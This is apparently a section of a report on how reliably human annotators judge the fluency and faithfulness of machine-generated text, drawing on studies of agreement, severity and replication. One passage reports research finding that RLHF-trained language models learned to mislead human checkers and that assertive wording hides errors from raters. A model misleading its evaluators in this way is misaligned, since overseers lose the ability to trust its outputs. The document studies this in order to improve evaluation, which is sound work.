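Linguists disagree most basically about whether a phrase contains an error at all. Even when labels, severity and exact boundaries are ignored, as in the first row of the table, only about half the marks match one made by another linguist. Some of the unmatched marks are errors the other linguist overlooked, since professionals find many more errors on a second pass, and others are matters of opinion.

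In *Agree to Disagree*, Popović (2021) examined which translation errors people disagree about. Fifteen students and researchers in computational linguistics highlighted problems in English reviews machine-translated into Croatian and Serbian. They marked passages that were hard to understand while the English was hidden, then changes in meaning while they could see it. They didn't have to name the type of error. Popović then looked for a linguistic cause behind each highlighted word and used the F1 formula to calculate the overlap between two people's highlighting.

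| Cause of the highlighted words | Overlap, without the source | Overlap, with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Word that doesn't exist | 89% | 85% |
| Wrong case | 82% | 78% |
| Wrong gender | 73% | 76% |
| Verb tense or mood | 70% | 65% |
| Word order | 64% | 60% |
| Omission | 20% | 35% |
| No identifiable cause | 28% | 20% |

Comprehension differs from fluency, because a clumsy sentence can be clear, but both are judged from the text alone. These annotators agreed well on definite grammatical errors. The problem was the last row, which made up 38% of all the words they highlighted without the source and 25% of those they highlighted with it. These marks came from personal taste, or from highlighting a whole stretch of text around one small fault. The overlaps can't be compared directly with Apple's 0.18 for grammar, which also required a shared label and came from stronger systems with fewer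 blatant errors. Still, linguists seem reliable when a text breaks a rule and much less so when it could merely be better.

Seeing the source sometimes led annotators to overlook errors. Some accepted a Croatian verb in the wrong tense when it matched the tense of the English verb. This is another reason to judge fluency before annotators see the source.

Annotators who agree that something is wrong may still disagree about where the error begins and ends. With faulty word order, one person marks the word that should move and another marks the whole phrase. *A Reproduction Study of an Annotation-based Human Evaluation of MT Outputs* (Popović and Belz, 2021) includes an eight-word Croatian sentence in which one annotator marked every word and another marked three. Agreement on omissions was so low in Popović's study partly because some people inserted one symbol for a missing phrase and others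 inserted one for each missing word. A line in the guidelines would fix this inconsistency. Differences over boundaries had a limited effect in the 2023 data, where measuring shared characters instead of counting any overlap as a match lowered agreement only from 0.51 to 0.43.

Region and register cause disagreements that careful annotation cannot remove. Arabic dialects have no fully standard spelling, so Magdy and colleagues accepted any spelling that native annotators recognised as usual in informal writing. Whether a word counts as misspelt therefore depends on the reader. *FRMT* (2022) tests translation into regional varieties, such as mainland and Taiwanese Mandarin, and had experts from both regions judge every output. Three experts from the same region reached a consistency of 70.4, where 100 is perfect. This figure compares scores rather than individual marks, so it will look better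 than an F1, but it suggests that people from one region can apply a common standard.

Some disagreements between annotators are matters of taste. One review in Popović's study mentioned the game *Last Night on Earth* by its full name and its initials, and the machine translated the name but left the initials in English. One annotator marked the translated name as the error, and the other marked the initials. Both choices were reasonable, and a rule on titles would have resolved the disagreement.

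### Minor or major

MQM gives a major error five times the weight of a minor one, so scores depend heavily on how annotators judge severity. Popović and Belz repeated the Croatian part of the earlier study with different annotators, who were translation students. For one system, Bing, the first group marked 30.2% of the words as inadequate and the second marked 33.9%. But the share of words marked as major errors rose from 13.2% to 21.2%, while the share marked as minor fell from 17.0% to 12.7%. If we weight these percentages five to one, the second group's penalty is 43% higher, although it marked only 12% more text. Most annotators in both groups said they often found it hard to tell major errors from minor ones.

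In *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation*, Iakivchuk (2026) argues that such differences reflect competing but consistent ideas of severity. The data are 34,192 segments from commercial translation work, annotated by professionals under MQM. Each segment is labelled "none", "minor" or "major" according to its worst error. Iakivchuk trained a language model to predict these labels, and it got about 60% right on new segments. Iakivchuk then trained a second model only on the segments the first got right, and a third only on those it got wrong.

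| Share of labels predicted correctly | Segments the first model got right | Segments it got wrong | Fresh mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 91% | 21% | 63% |
| Third model | 15% | 53% | 28% |

Each model did much better on its own kind of segment and worse than random guessing on the other kind. Iakivchuk concludes that the data contain incompatible standards of severity, since every model should have done poorly on segments that were simply difficult.

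The pattern fits that explanation, but careless labelling could produce something very similar. The third model was trained only on segments whose label differed from the one the first model predicted. If it simply ruled out the predicted label and chose at random between the other two, it would be right half the time, close to the 53% it achieved. The analysis also uses only one label per segment, so it can't compare two linguists' verdicts on the same text. It suggests starting a second check with segments where a trained model and the annotator disagree. That is sensible whichever of them is right, and even if the explanation is wrong.

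### Why better systems are harder to rank

Suppose system P makes 60 major and 150 minor errors in 100 segments, while system Q makes 40 and 140. Under the usual weights of five points for a major error and one for a minor error, their penalties are 450 and 340, and major errors account for 100 points of the 110-point gap. Later versions of both systems make only four major errors each, but P still makes 50 minor errors and Q makes 40, so the penalties are 70 and 60. A linguist who accepts ten of P's stiff phrases as ordinary formal prose would give the new versions equal penalties. The same tolerance would have reduced the earlier gap only from 110 points to 100.

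Apple's researchers say minor errors matter more and more because they increasingly distinguish strong systems from one another. Agreement about minor errors is usually poor, and in both WMT collections it was lower than for major errors. In Apple's own collection, agreement was higher for minor errors (0.27) than for major ones (0.20), which may be due to disputes about severity. If two linguists each mark 18 minor errors and two major ones, and each calls the other's major errors minor, they agree on no major errors but may still agree on many minor ones.

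The repeated Croatian study agrees with the WMT data. Across 1,303 sentences, the two groups' counts of words marked as major errors correlated at 0.58 for comprehension and 0.66 for adequacy. For minor errors, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.39. The systems' overall rates of major error correlated between the studies at 0.99 or above, while those for minor errors correlated at 0.67 and 0.36. These system-level correlations are less informative than they seem, because there were only three systems and one was much worse than the others.

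The gaps between systems were already small in 2020. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists the MQM penalties that professionals gave that year's English–German systems. Five of the seven scored between 2.25 and 2.48 points per segment. Two of these scored 2.33 and 2.35, a difference of one minor error in every 50 segments.

Confirming such small gaps takes a great deal of text. If the difference between two systems' penalties varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 3 points, a 95% margin as narrow as the gap takes

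n = (1.96 × 3 / gap)²

segments. A gap of 0.23 needs about 650, which the 1,418 segments in the 2020 test set easily cover. A gap of 0.02 needs about 86,000.

Rating scales have a similar problem when nearly every text gets the top score, as the Luxembourgish answers did for factual accuracy. Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, had two people per language rate the fluency of 810 generated texts from 1 to 5. The Indonesian texts averaged 4.93, and the rank correlation between the two annotators was 0.24. For Acehnese, which the models wrote much less reliably, the correlation was 0.77. The Javanese ratings were more spread out than the Indonesian ones but still correlated at only 0.33, so clustering near the top score isn't the only cause of low agreement.

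### Repeating a fluency study

Repeating a study with new people tests its reliability directly. ReproHum, a project shared among many research groups, does this for published evaluations of generated text. In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) repeated a fluency test by August and colleagues (2022), who had three systems write definitions of scientific terms. Two annotators rated the same 300 definitions from 1 ("not at all" fluent) to 4 ("very").

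| System | Original average | Repeat average |
|---|---|---|
| SVM-Reranker | 3.71 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| DExpert | 2.33 | 1.81 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The systems ranked in the same order, and the best system's lead over each of the others was again statistically significant. But its average rating was now 3.02, which no longer supports August and colleagues' description of it as close to "very" fluent.

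The new annotators, a doctoral student in language technology and a linguistics researcher, had no training, whereas both original annotators had some and one was an author of the paper. Li and colleagues also had to write new examples for the instructions because they couldn't obtain the originals. Both new annotators reported marking down otherwise excellent definitions for stray punctuation or misplaced symbols, and one had counted factual accuracy as part of fluency. Linguists, too, can evidently misread the word "fluency" if nobody defines it. The original annotators would have been less likely to confuse accuracy with fluency because they judged accuracy in a separate task.

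Another replication was less successful. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, tried to reproduce a comparison in which people judged how fluently a language model and several simpler methods had continued a text. They had little information about the original procedure and no access to the original participants, and they didn't get the original result. They then tried a broader group of people, asked the same people again at a different time, and changed the definition of fluency. *ReproHum #0927-03* concludes that the original study had collected too few ratings and that the task was probably ambiguous. Paying for more ratings would have fixed only the first problem.

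### Which fluency scores can be used

The definitions study shows that a ranking can be reliable even when individual ratings are noisy. Scores for a single system had a standard deviation of about 1.1 in the repeat, so one rating is weak evidence about a definition. With 100 definitions per system, however, the difference between two systems' averages has a standard error of at most about 0.16, and the best system led by 0.62. The systems were also easier to rank because the worst output was obviously bad. For example, one DExpert definition of distributed computing ended with the words "between-Consequently-integrates".

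Fluency scores are reliable enough to choose between systems that differ clearly, provided the same linguists judge a large sample from each. They can also show that a new version of a system has become noticeably worse. Systems whose scores have overlapping margins of error are better reported as tied.

An absolute claim such as "our system writes almost perfect Finnish" is much weaker, because all the scores can shift by half a point or more when new annotators do the rating. It is safer to have the same people rate the system's texts and human-written texts, without knowing which are which, and compare the scores than to rely on the label attached to a score.

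Counts by category need similar caution. If one study finds twice as many awkward phrases as grammatical errors and another finds the reverse, the annotators may only have separated the two categories differently. Combining the language categories into one count removes that disagreement, but not disagreements about severity.

A developer can usually act on one linguist's report of a non-existent word or a wrong case ending. But when a linguist calls a phrase stilted, it is worth asking a second linguist to judge the sentence without seeing the first one's mark.

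## How reliably linguists judge faithfulness

An annotator checking a translation usually knows where to look for evidence, because each sentence appears next to its source sentence. Even so, professionals disagree about many mistranslations and omissions. Summaries and chatbot answers are harder to check because a sentence may draw on several parts of a long document or on none. The annotator has to pick out each claim, search the source for support, and decide whether the support is good enough.

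Suppose a program turns the museum's notice into an item for a tourist website: "The museum closes at 4 p.m. on Friday. Friday evening tickets expire on 13 June. Last month's storm damaged the roof. The museum usually opens on Friday evenings."

| Claim | Evidence in the notice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The museum closes at 4 p.m. on Friday | The same statement | Supported |
| Friday evening tickets expire on 13 June | They "remain valid until 30 June" | Contradicted |
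| A storm damaged the roof | Repairs, but no cause | Plausible addition |
| The museum usually opens on Friday evenings | Tickets exist for Friday evening | Reasonable inference |

The storm claim is unfaithful even if a newspaper confirms it. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, had a model produce such additions. For example, the model added to a hotel's "Walking distance to the beach" that a farmers' market was held there every Saturday, which nobody could confirm or rule out from the source.

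Most readers would accept the inference about Friday evenings, but a strict reader could object that the tickets might be for a single concert. Both read the notice correctly. They disagree about how much certainty an inference needs, which only the guidelines can settle.

An annotator can confirm that a claim is supported by finding a single passage, but has to read the whole source to be sure that a claim is unsupported. That takes seconds for the museum notice and about two hours for a 30,000-word contract. Annotators in a hurry will therefore tend to call supported claims unsupported, or trust claims they haven't checked.

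### Language skills and subject knowledge

Some faithfulness problems are grammatical. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by language models, including GPT-5, in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. One source reported Turkey's claim that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which the summary changed to "Syrian airspace". The summary contradicts the source if "its" means Turkey's. In another summary, a factory had moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

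Linguists have practice in noticing such double readings, and they should also be good at noticing changes in certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies these changes in language models' rewrites of scientific findings. If a source says a drug may reduce pain and the summary says it does, every name and number still matches, so someone who checks only those will miss the change. Under a useful rule from Ding and colleagues, a summary may confidently repeat a statement from a clearly named source, but it has to keep the uncertainty of a statement from an anonymous source. Their annotators were two graduate students in language technology, not linguists.

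Judging faithfulness can require knowledge that linguistic training doesn't provide. In one example, the source said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had become the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and the summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament. Golf fans know that the winner gets a green jacket, but a linguist who doesn't know this and doesn't think to look it up will call the summary's sentence invented.

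The opposite mistake, accepting a claim that the source doesn't support, is harder to notice. A source described the Booker Prize shortlist in the prize's 46th year, and a summary called it the 2014 shortlist. All the annotators in *FaithBench*, the earlier collection from which Ding and colleagues took the summary, accepted this as consistent with the source. The year is right, but the source doesn't give it. Annotators can supply a missing fact without realising it.

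For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 annotators, mostly specialists in detecting invented content, check summaries by ten language models. The annotators struggled with European sports terms in a pilot, so the organisers removed the sports items. That was reasonable for a research collection, but a company that publishes sports summaries can't leave sports out. The agreement figures also come from an easier set of topics than the study started with.

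Factuality is harder to judge than faithfulness because the annotator has to assess claims that the source doesn't settle, and the source itself may be wrong. *What's Going On With Me* examined letters in which GPT-4 explained hospital discharge letters to patients. Of 860 sentences, 616 drew on the discharge letters and 207 contained medical information that GPT-4 had added. Only 31 of the 860 were medically incorrect, so at least 176 of the additions weren't marked as errors. A careful linguist could probably have found most of the additions, but finding the 31 errors takes medical knowledge, and some of them may be in sentences that drew on the discharge letters.

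### Confident wording

The best-known evidence that style affects factual judgements comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Its annotators were crowdworkers hired through Prolific, all native English speakers. In the first experiment, they judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four language models and by people. One group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, including factual errors and "inconsistency", which meant misrepresenting the request and is close to unfaithfulness. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5.

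The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less.

As a further test, the experiment included some answers that a model had written for a different request. As expected, annotators gave these answers low marks for relevance and consistency with the request. But they also reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in them. The mismatch should not have affected either judgment, because the instructions were to judge facts "regardless of what the request said", and whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request.

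Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly decided an answer was bad and then expected it to contain errors of every kind. Factual errors have another possible explanation. If the request is about one kettle and the answer describes another, "it holds 1.7 litres" may be false of the kettle in the request. This can't explain the extra self-contradictions, because whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request.

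The second experiment tested confidence directly. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the three authors carefully checked a smaller sample. The table excludes refusals.

| Share of answers with an error | Factual, crowdworkers | Factual, authors | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, authors |
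|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Told to be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found factual errors in cautious answers at more than half the rate the authors did, but in assertive answers at only about a tenth of the authors' rate. The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, while the authors thought they were the least accurate.

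The percentages are rough, corresponding to about 6, 12 and 14 answers with factual errors out of 50 to 60 of each kind. The rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could therefore be chance, or it could be real, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing and could recognise assertive answers, and they acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

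Haste probably contributed. Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of answers and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. With so little time, they had to choose what to look up, and they may have thought that confidently worded answers didn't need checking.

Complex vocabulary didn't have the same effect on reports of factual errors as a confident tone. When the researchers told the models to use long words and technical terms, crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% of answers, compared with 5.1% when the models used simple language. But they overlooked repetition in both the complex and the assertive answers, so a polished style can hide some faults.

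### Newer models and professional annotators

Training can make the problem worse. Developers often train language models to produce answers that people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Hosking and colleagues' data, answers that sounded more assertive also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), so RLHF could reward assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues found tentative signs of this in one model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the effect of the training more directly. People checking the model's programs misjudged them 45.7% of the time after RLHF, up from 31.3% before. On a question-answering task, people also became more likely to accept wrong answers with complete confidence.

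*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin as well as English. It too recruited participants through Prolific, and they reported their own language proficiency.

No published study appears to have repeated the assertiveness experiment with professional linguists. The closest evidence concerns fluency and is fairly reassuring. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), four professional translators judged each comparison between a machine and a human translation. When the human version was more fluent but less accurate, they preferred it more strongly for fluency but did not prefer it for adequacy. Fluency may sway ordinary users more. In a small pilot, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), fluency errors affected users' trust in a translation more than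 errors of meaning did.

The translators had to compare two versions of the same content, which gave them an advantage many fact-checkers lack. A linguist checking a summary of a 40-page report may be more easily swayed by its confident tone than the translators were.

A developer can test its own linguists by planting the same false claim in two versions of a text, one plain and one confident, and showing each version to half the team. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, contains suitable examples, including a wrong answer that begins "It is an indisputable fact that" and another that cites a 2021 paper for the false claim that overcharging kills phones. Because only the wording changes, this design avoids a problem in Hosking and colleagues' work, where the assertive answers may also have contained more errors. If linguists catch 80% of the plain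 errors and 65% of the confident ones, about 135 judgements of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Checking one claim at a time

Most collections of human faithfulness judgements have one label for each summary. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, argue that annotators accept summaries that are mostly right instead of applying this rule.

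One study had five language models label every sentence in four collections of summaries, then combined each summary's labels in two ways. The minimum is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful, and the average is the share of faithful sentences. If two of three sentences are faithful, the minimum is 0 and the average is 0.67. On two of the collections, all five models' averages matched the existing labels better than their minimums did. On the other two, this was true of three of the five models.

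The average has a built-in advantage over the minimum, because one mistake by a model can change the minimum from 1 to 0 but changes the average only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked samples of the models' labels by hand and calculated how many mistakes a model could make without invalidating the comparison. All five models were within that limit.

A more serious problem is that one of the two clearest results comes from HaluEval, a collection whose labels may not be human. Zhang and colleagues treat them as human, but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as the annotator. Without HaluEval, the evidence for averaging by people is weaker, but some remains. The other clear result comes from AggreFact-Other, where all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful. A reviewer checked 28 of the flagged sentences and found 22 of them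 unfaithful.

Judging each claim separately makes it harder for annotators to pass a summary on its general impression. A sentence is often too large a unit. For example, "The museum closes at 4 p.m. on Friday because a storm damaged the roof" contains a supported closing time and an unsupported cause. Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same averaging within sentences. But there is no agreed way to divide a text into claims, and Jing and colleagues point out that the boundary between facts can be fuzzy. If annotators divide the text differently, their counts of unsupported claims won't be comparable, so it is better to divide it once and give everyone the same list.

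Small annotation errors also accumulate when a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a summary. If an annotator wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, a faithful summary with 20 claims has a 33% chance of failing (1 − 0.98²⁰). A study should therefore report the share of unsupported claims as well as the share of summaries that contain one, and have someone recheck the rejected claims.

How long it takes to check a claim depends on what counts as a claim. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) report in *MUCH* that people can check about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. But these "claims" were fragments that a program had cut at punctuation marks and common words, and they averaged only about 18 characters. The annotators also had a Wikipedia page that usually contained the answer, and they judged factuality rather than faithfulness. Checking complete claims from a long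 report will take much longer.

### Asking for evidence

Annotators can also be wrong because they misread the source or miss the relevant part of it. The clearest examples come from *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025). TREC is a series of search system evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. The systems in this evaluation answered questions and cited web passages as evidence. Annotators trained by NIST judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence gave it full, partial or no support.

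The annotators labeled 22 topics unaided, and their 6,742 labels matched those of the language model GPT-4o 56% of the time (kappa about 0.33). For another 14 topics they saw GPT-4o's label first, and they agreed with it 72% of the time (kappa about 0.57). As in the ESA experiment with GEMBA's marks, the increase may only show that annotators accepted the model's suggestions. The difference in topics may also have contributed.

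To find out who was right, another person rechecked 537 cases from both parts of the study in which the annotator and GPT-4o had disagreed. This person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of the cases from unaided work and 52% of the others, and with the original annotator in 31% and 37%. In the remaining cases, all three labels were different.

That result is worrying for human annotation, but it depends on one person's standards. The rechecker found full support for half of the disputed sentences, whereas the original annotators had found no support for 47% of them. Someone stricter might have sided with the annotators more often. Although individual labels often differed, people and GPT-4o ranked the competing systems in much the same order, with rank correlations above 0.79.

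Some annotators missed support that was explicitly stated in the middle or at the end of a passage, although the passages were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long. Others rated sentences as fully supported when the passage didn't support them at all, perhaps because they remembered the facts from elsewhere. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as the same thing, overlooked the ends of sentences, and rated sentences as partially supported when only the general theme matched.

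Requiring annotators to quote the source would prevent many mistakes based on memory, because an annotator who remembers a claim as true will find nothing to quote if the source doesn't support it. The quotations would also show whether two annotators who disagree were looking at different passages or reading the same passage differently. A quotation can't show that a claim has no support, so for those verdicts annotators can quote the closest passage and explain what is missing, and a second person can search the source again.

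Ding and colleagues found that locating evidence took more time than any other part of the work, so their software highlighted passages that seemed relevant to each sentence. *FaithBench* used a similar tool. Highlighting speeds up the search but may discourage people from reading the rest of the source, which matters most when an exception or correction appears several pages after the highlighted passage.

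### The "cannot tell" label

Dentan and colleagues at first let annotators label a claim neutral if it was ambiguous or irrelevant to the question. This label caused most of the disagreements, so they removed it and had all the claims labelled again as correct or incorrect. They then kept only the answers for which two language models agreed about every claim, which removed 39% of the claims. Cohen's kappa between two human annotators was 0.797 on a sample taken before this filtering and 0.922 on one taken after it.

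The researchers had discarded many of the hardest claims, so the higher figure doesn't show that annotators do better without a neutral label. A company that has to check every sentence in a report can't discard any. Without the label, an uncertain annotator has to guess, and the guess looks the same in the data as a confident verdict.

*FaithBench* had two labels for doubtful cases. "Benign" meant that a claim went beyond the source but was true or sensible enough for a reader to welcome, and "questionable" meant that people might disagree about it. After the annotators had discussed their disagreements, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for the clear labels alone, and 0.58 when the researchers counted "questionable" separately and treated "benign" as acceptable. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, even though most of the annotators were specialists. The summaries were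 unusually difficult because the researchers had chosen ones on which automatic detectors disagreed.

To use a label that means "people might disagree", annotators have to predict other people's opinions. Ding and colleagues replaced it with labels that give the reason for the doubt. A sentence is "out-dependent" if the source supports it only when combined with outside knowledge, and the annotator must give a URL for that knowledge. It is "ambiguous" if it has two readings with different verdicts, and the annotator must record both. About 9% of the sentences were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous.

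These labels are more useful because an editor can act on them, by deciding whether readers will know about green jackets or by rewriting a sentence with two readings. Annotators can still make ordinary mistakes with them. Ding et al. thank a colleague who corrected dozens of errors in their own labels.

Guidelines for a faithfulness study should reserve "cannot tell" for text or sources that the annotator can't understand. The label shouldn't cover claims that the source doesn't mention. The notice doesn't mention a storm, so the storm claim is clearly unsupported. In a factuality study, that omission doesn't settle whether the storm happened, and an annotator who can't find a reliable report of it should be able to choose "cannot tell".

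### How much inference to allow

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, show how far people and a language model can differ in judging inferences. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Four trained people scored 60 of these, with three people scoring each one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them for faithfulness.

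In one interview, the interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated this 4.89 out of 5, but Claude gave it the equivalent of 2 because the interviewer hadn't explicitly said so. In another case, a teacher said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. People rated this 2.22, while Claude rated it 5.

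The first case looks like a disagreement about how much a reader may infer. In the second, Claude seems to have accepted a sentence that was on the right topic but had little support in the remark. A strict annotator would have rejected both interpretations, so Claude wasn't simply the stricter of the two.

These examples are among the largest disagreements in the study, and people and Claude used different criteria. The human score combined accuracy, nuance and coherence, and the rubric rewarded meaning "beyond the literal text", while Claude's faithfulness score penalised unsupported information. People also disagreed with each other. The reliability of one person's scores was only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect, though averaging three people's scores raised it to between 0.74 and 0.78.

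Under a strict rule, annotators reject a claim if it could be false while the source is true. "The museum usually opens on Friday evenings" fails because the museum could sell tickets for one Friday concert and close on all other Friday evenings. "The museum will be closed at 6 p.m. on Friday" passes, although the notice doesn't mention 6 p.m. A looser rule would accept whatever an ordinary reader would conclude. The strict rule suits contracts and medical instructions, while the looser one suits summaries of interviews, where refusing to infer anything would leave out much of what people meant. Either way, the guidelines need examples of claims that pass and claims that fail, and annotators should mark accepted inferences separately so that the developer can count them under a different rule later.

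### When to add a subject expert

A linguist can work alone when the source is short, its terms are familiar and the study measures only faithfulness. The linguist needs a subject expert when they can't tell whether two technical terms mean the same thing, when the study also covers whether claims are true, or when a mistake could injure someone or cost a lot of money.

The linguist can check each claim first and pass on to the expert only those that depend on outside knowledge. At the rate Ding and colleagues found, that would be about 90 of every 1,000 sentences, and for GPT-4's letters to patients it would be about 240. The expert should also get a random sample of the claims the linguist accepted, mixed in unmarked, because people don't always notice when they are relying on outside knowledge, as the Booker Prize example shows.

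Omissions need a different procedure, because the linguist has no sentence to pass on to an expert. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, since the reviewer has to notice what is missing. An expert can list the essential facts in each source before anyone reads the summaries, and the linguist can then check each summary against that list.

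Sometimes judging faithfulness takes both a linguist and a doctor. Suppose a discharge letter tells a patient to avoid ibuprofen and similar drugs, and the summary says "avoid painkillers". The linguist will notice that the summary forbids more than the letter does, and the doctor will know that this could stop the patient from taking paracetamol, which the letter allows.
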